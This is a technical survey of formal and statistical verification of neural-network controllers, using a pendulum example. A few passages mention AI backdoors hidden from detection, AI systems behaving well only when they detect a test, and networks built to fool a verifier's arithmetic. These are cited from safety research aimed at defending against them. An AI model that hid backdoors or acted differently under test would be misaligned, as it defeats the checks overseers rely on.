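- Exact arithmetic in the solver removes its rounding errors, but is probably too slow, and the result applies only if the network also runs in exact arithmetic.
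- Rounding every bound outwards is faster, but the proof then depends on how the deployed network does its sums. A different processor or a less precise number format can invalidate it.
- Restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed numbers can make the verifier and the network agree exactly. Researchers know less about how to train such networks.

An attacker can exploit the second problem by building a network that behaves well in the verifier's arithmetic but badly on a particular kind of hardware.

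### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, and they contain bugs. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proving every instance of one benchmark, but the organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that a false proof is hard to notice when no tool finds a counterexample.

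They therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The training made each network wrong at the planted inputs but robust nearly everywhere else, so that the quick searches verifiers run first would miss the errors. Any tool that claims a proof for one of these instances must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version that is now part of the competition. A verifier that passes the test may still have bugs that affect other kinds of problem.

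A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds this feature to Marabou. The proof is a tree whose branches fix units as on or off until the remaining linear inequalities contradict each other. For example, the conditions s > 0 and −s > 0 for the two-unit pendulum controller conflict because adding them gives 0 > 0. The checker needs only the multiplier for each inequality in the sum, and here both multipliers are 1. If a rounding error made Marabou wrongly rule out a branch, the sum does not give a contradiction and the checker warns the user.

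The checker then has to be correct instead. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, to prove properties of the checker itself (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), is slower than the C++ program because it uses numbers of unlimited precision. The proofs can also become very large. If true claims always had short proofs, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Each verifier also needs its own way of producing proofs, so Marabou's checker can't check most other tools' results.

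Polytopic trees would be easier to check because they already store most of their proof. A checker would recompute each polytope's image with exact fractions, then test that the polytope lies inside its cell and that its image lies inside the parent polytope. It would reject the polytopes that Sadraddini and colleagues lengthened across a cell border, including the one that labels an unsafe starting state of the pendulum as safe.

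## What can be guaranteed when the controller or the plant is a black box?

A finite number of observations of a black-box closed loop cannot prove that it is safe from every starting state. A proof also needs a known limit on how the loop behaves between the observed states. Without that limit, random test runs can still bound the share of starting states that fail, which is a weaker guarantee.

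The term "black box" covers three situations:

- Engineers can read a controller's weights but cannot understand what they do. Sadraddini and colleagues use the term in this way to explain why guarantees for learned controllers are hard to obtain.
- Engineers cannot read the weights at all. A supplier might deliver the controller as a sealed device that accepts a state and returns an input.
- Engineers have no model of the plant, and can only run the machine and measure what it does.

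The exact methods require every weight of the controller and every matrix of the plant. A verifier can use them to compute a controller's affine cells even if nobody understands why the weights have their values, but not if the weights are hidden.

### A sealed controller

Suppose that a supplier delivers the two-unit pendulum controller as a sealed device. An engineer queries it at 10,000 states, on an even grid of 100 angles by 100 velocities, and every torque is as expected. The device could still contain one extra cell, centred on θ = 0.07 and ω = 0, with the rule

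u = −30θ − 5ω + 1.4.

This is the hand-picked regulator from earlier, shifted so that it holds the pendulum at 0.07 instead of upright. A pendulum at rest at 0.07 would move into the goal box without the extra cell, but with the cell it stays there forever. Trajectories that start in a small ellipse around that state never leave the ellipse. A cell 0.002 radians wide and 0.009 radians per second high fits between two rows of the grid and traps about one in 35,000 of the permitted states.

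A finer grid would find this cell but miss a smaller one, because any finite set of queries leaves gaps that a small enough cell can fit into. The clean device and the tampered one then give the same answers to those queries, so a verifier that certifies the clean device also wrongly certifies the tampered one. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both devices give the same answer to each query and so lead to the same next query.

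Someone could hide such a cell on purpose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI model may contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

### What a Lipschitz bound adds

A continuous controller can hide a small cell only if its output changes steeply at the edge. A Lipschitz constant L limits the steepness, by requiring

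|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

For the two-unit controller, the torque changes by at most 15 per radian and 1.5 per radian per second. Every permitted state lies within 0.0012 radians and 0.01 radians per second of a query on the engineer's grid, so its torque is within 0.033 of a recorded one. The recorded torques near the hidden cell are about −1.05, but the torque at the cell's centre would have to be −0.7. The 10,000 queries therefore rule out the cell if the supplier can guarantee these limits on how fast the torque changes.

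A full proof needs a finer grid. To know the torque to within 0.01 everywhere, the engineer can query the centres of rectangles 0.00067 radians wide and 0.0067 radians per second high, which takes 360 × 300 = 108,000 queries. The remaining error changes the velocity by at most 0.0001 per step, and a verifier can treat it as a disturbance. The proof then covers every starting state, including those the engineer did not query.

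The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 300 values per coordinate, a plant with twelve state variables would need about 5 × 10²⁹ queries.

Sharper bounds reduce the cost considerably. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses a grid to check a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state and proves safety if the closed loop changes this number only in a permitted way. If a state lies within τ of a grid state, the controller's output differs by at most L_π τ between the two, and the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The change in B then differs by at most

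τ L_B(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)),

where L_π, L_f and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of the controller, the plant and B. If the condition holds at every grid state with this much to spare, it holds everywhere.

For the pendulum, with distance measured as the sum of the coordinate differences, the factor after L_B is about 175. This figure leaves out the 0.01 that multiplies the torque in the plant's rule. Including it reduces the factor to 12, so the grid can be almost 15 times coarser in each direction and needs about 200 times fewer states. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) achieves a larger reduction by changing the certificate itself. In one of its examples, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

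The same approach works for an unknown plant. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes several methods that combine a grid of samples with Lipschitz conditions to obtain deterministic guarantees without a model.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) estimates the Lipschitz constant L from a separate set of samples. The steepest slope between samples is only a lower bound on L, because samples that miss a hidden cell also miss its steep edge. Such an estimate therefore supports only a probabilistic guarantee.

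*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) sets L = 1 in a test with a neural controller because the closed loop is stable, but a stable loop can have L > 1. The hand-picked pendulum regulator is stable, yet two states that differ only by 0.01 in angle are 2 per cent further apart one step later, because they then also differ by 0.002 in velocity. The paper also suggests computing L with a formal method, which would be safer but requires access to the weights.

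A decision tree has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps between leaves. In two dimensions, four extra tests are enough to cut out of a leaf a small box that queries can miss. A list of possible thresholds can replace the Lipschitz bound. If every threshold is one of 20 known values per coordinate, the tree's action is constant on each of 21 × 21 = 441 boxes, so one query in each box determines the whole tree's behaviour. With twelve state variables, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁵ boxes.

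Better use of the samples can't remove the exponential growth in general. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many random runs it takes to reconstruct the set of states that a closed loop can occupy at time T. Every state in the true set must lie within r of the estimate, and the reverse. Let n be the number of state variables, R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and L the Lipschitz constant of the motion, so that distances grow by a factor of at most e^(LT). They prove that with fewer than

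½ (e^(LT) R / 2r)ⁿ ln(1/2δ)

runs, every method of estimation fails on some system with a probability above δ. If distances can grow tenfold, r is half of R and δ is 1 per cent, this is about 200 runs for two state variables and 2 × 10¹² for twelve.

The theorem concerns the worst system in a class and assumes independent random starting states. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, choosing starting states adaptively gave better estimates from the same number of runs, but did not change how the number of runs needed grows with dimension.

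### What random tests guarantee

Statistical tests avoid this growth by tolerating a small probability of failure. Suppose that an engineer draws n starting states independently, runs the closed loop from each one until a deadline, and sees no failures. If the failure probability were above ε, this would happen with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer can therefore claim a failure probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

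n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13,809 runs. A controller that fails from more than one in a thousand starts has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing this test. The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, and the controller can be a network, a tree or a sealed device.

The failure probability can still be bounded if a few runs fail. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the general formula, which uses the binomial distribution. One failure in 13,809 runs would raise the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0012.

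Even so, a machine that starts a thousand times a day could fail daily and still satisfy ε = 0.001. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at most once in a billion starts would take about 14 billion runs.

Smaller samples can miss whole regions. In the two-unit example, where the earlier proof needed no samples, 100 uniform samples have a probability of about 0.36 of missing the trapped parallelogram, which covers about 1 per cent of the permitted states. The probability of missing its lower half, the triangle with ω ≤ 0, is about 0.6.

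The guarantee also applies only to initial states drawn from the distribution used in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without an intervention. This might suggest that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, but that could stop being true if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Even if they don't, a million miles without an intervention give only 63 per cent confidence in that rate, and 95 per cent confidence takes three million.

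### Scenario and conformal methods

Engineers may want to know where the machine will end up, as well as how often it fails. The simplest approach, called the holdout method, is to choose a set of states in advance and count how many fresh runs end outside it. Dietrich and colleagues compare this method with two alternatives.

Scenario optimisation fits the smallest set of a given shape around the observed end states. Because the set is chosen using the data, it needs more runs for the same guarantee than a set fixed in advance. For a two-dimensional box with four adjustable sides, ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶ require about 21,000 runs instead of 13,809. The user can discard the most extreme runs to get a smaller box, but the same guarantee then requires even more runs.

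Conformal prediction enlarges an existing set using scores from fresh runs. Each score measures how far outside the set a run ends. With 999 runs and a permitted error rate of 1 per cent, the 990th smallest score becomes the new limit. On average over repeated calibrations, at least 99 per cent of further runs fall within this limit. The percentage for a single calibration varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

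The error rate must be chosen before the scores are seen. Dietrich and colleagues point out that an earlier paper set it from the observed number of failures, which invalidates the guarantee. Their correction allows for every possible number of failures, which makes the conformal bound looser than the holdout bound. All three methods need independent runs from a single distribution.

### Learning the plant from data

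A learned plant model lets a verifier make predictions about a controller before anyone runs it. Earlier data-driven reachability methods enclose the future states using measured trajectories and an assumed noise bound. According to *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), their guarantee holds only if the bound covers all the noise that occurs. Purely statistical methods need no such bound, but their guarantee may not apply to a new controller, because the controller generates different inputs from those in the data. The 2026 method fits a model by least squares, bounds the model's prediction errors by conformal prediction, and then propagates the starting set and the set of inputs as zonotopes.

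Calibration cannot reveal a mode that is missing from the data. If a pendulum stays below θ = 0.1 throughout data collection, a linear model fits its motion perfectly and the estimated error is close to zero. The data would be the same with a stiff wall, a soft wall or no wall, but at θ = 0.12 the actual wall changes the velocity by 0.2 per step, a fifth of the permitted speed.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compute conformal intervals for the unknown dynamics at each time step, then check that the system stays safe for every motion within them. They also train controllers so that this check succeeds over a longer horizon. Long horizons are difficult for any method of this kind because the chances of error add up. If each of 50 intervals has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the simplest bound guarantees only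 a 50 per cent chance that all are correct.

### Finding a tree without a model

If the plant is a black box, engineers can at least choose a controller they can read. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree by running candidates on a deterministic plant, without using the plant's equations. The user supplies a list of permitted thresholds, a maximum tree size, a finite set of starting states and a step limit. For a reach-avoid task, the algorithm returns the tree that needs the fewest steps to reach the goal from its worst starting state.

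The number of candidate trees grows quickly with the number of tests. A tree shape with n tests allows pⁿaⁿ⁺¹ trees if each test is chosen from p conditions and each leaf from a actions. Three tests, 40 conditions and two actions give 40³ × 2⁴ = 1,024,000 trees.

The algorithm skips most of them by recording which states each run visits. Suppose a tree tests x ≥ 1, and the smallest x for which the test was true during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would produce the same run, so the algorithm tries 3 next. It also stops a run once the tree being tested can no longer beat the best one found so far, and neither shortcut can discard a better tree.

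For trees of depth two and 100 starting states, skipping had the following effect:

| Task | Trees tried without skipping | Trees tried with skipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2.2 million | 88,000 | 7.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Mountain car | 518,000 | 24,000 | 6.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Pendulum swing-up | 845,000 | 205,000 | 131 s | 24 s |

Larger trees and finer thresholds increase the search space exponentially. At depth three with 20 thresholds per coordinate, the pendulum search took about six minutes on average.

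The returned tree is optimal among the permitted trees for the listed starting states. A tree with a threshold between two listed values might do better. The returned tree could also fail from a starting state between two tested ones, so certifying it for a continuous set of starting states requires a plant model or a bound on how the plant behaves between samples. But if no permitted tree works from the listed starting states, none works from any larger set that contains them.

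### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees from controllers to AI systems in general, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a world model, which corresponds to the plant model, with a safety specification and a verifier. They argue that tests alone are not enough, because an AI system may meet unfamiliar situations or behave well only when it detects a test. The verifier may supply a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof, but the world model has to include every effect relevant to the specification. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn such models as they act, in a form that a verifier can analyse. Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting a readable program from a network and proving the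 program correct, with addition as a toy example. The proof would cover only the extracted program, so engineers would have to run that program instead of the network, as with trees that imitate networks.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, while biology and human society have no complete set of rules to encode. He cites the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified its software but not its hardware or the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that even small language models have too many weights to verify, and that someone would still have to show that a world model matches reality. The verified racing cars that crashed when their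 scanners missed shiny walls support this point. A reader replied to Dickson that many proposals are narrower than he suggests. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens does not require simulating a human body. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound verifier has limits that more computing power cannot remove, though these limits need not prevent useful proofs about particular systems.

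Guaranteed safety remains on research agendas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it but says that sound models of the physical world are challenging to build, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The British research agency ARIA has funded the approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from that work to verification tools. It also says that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" is less likely than before. The programme,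 which ends in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity, where a proof can apply directly to the code that runs.
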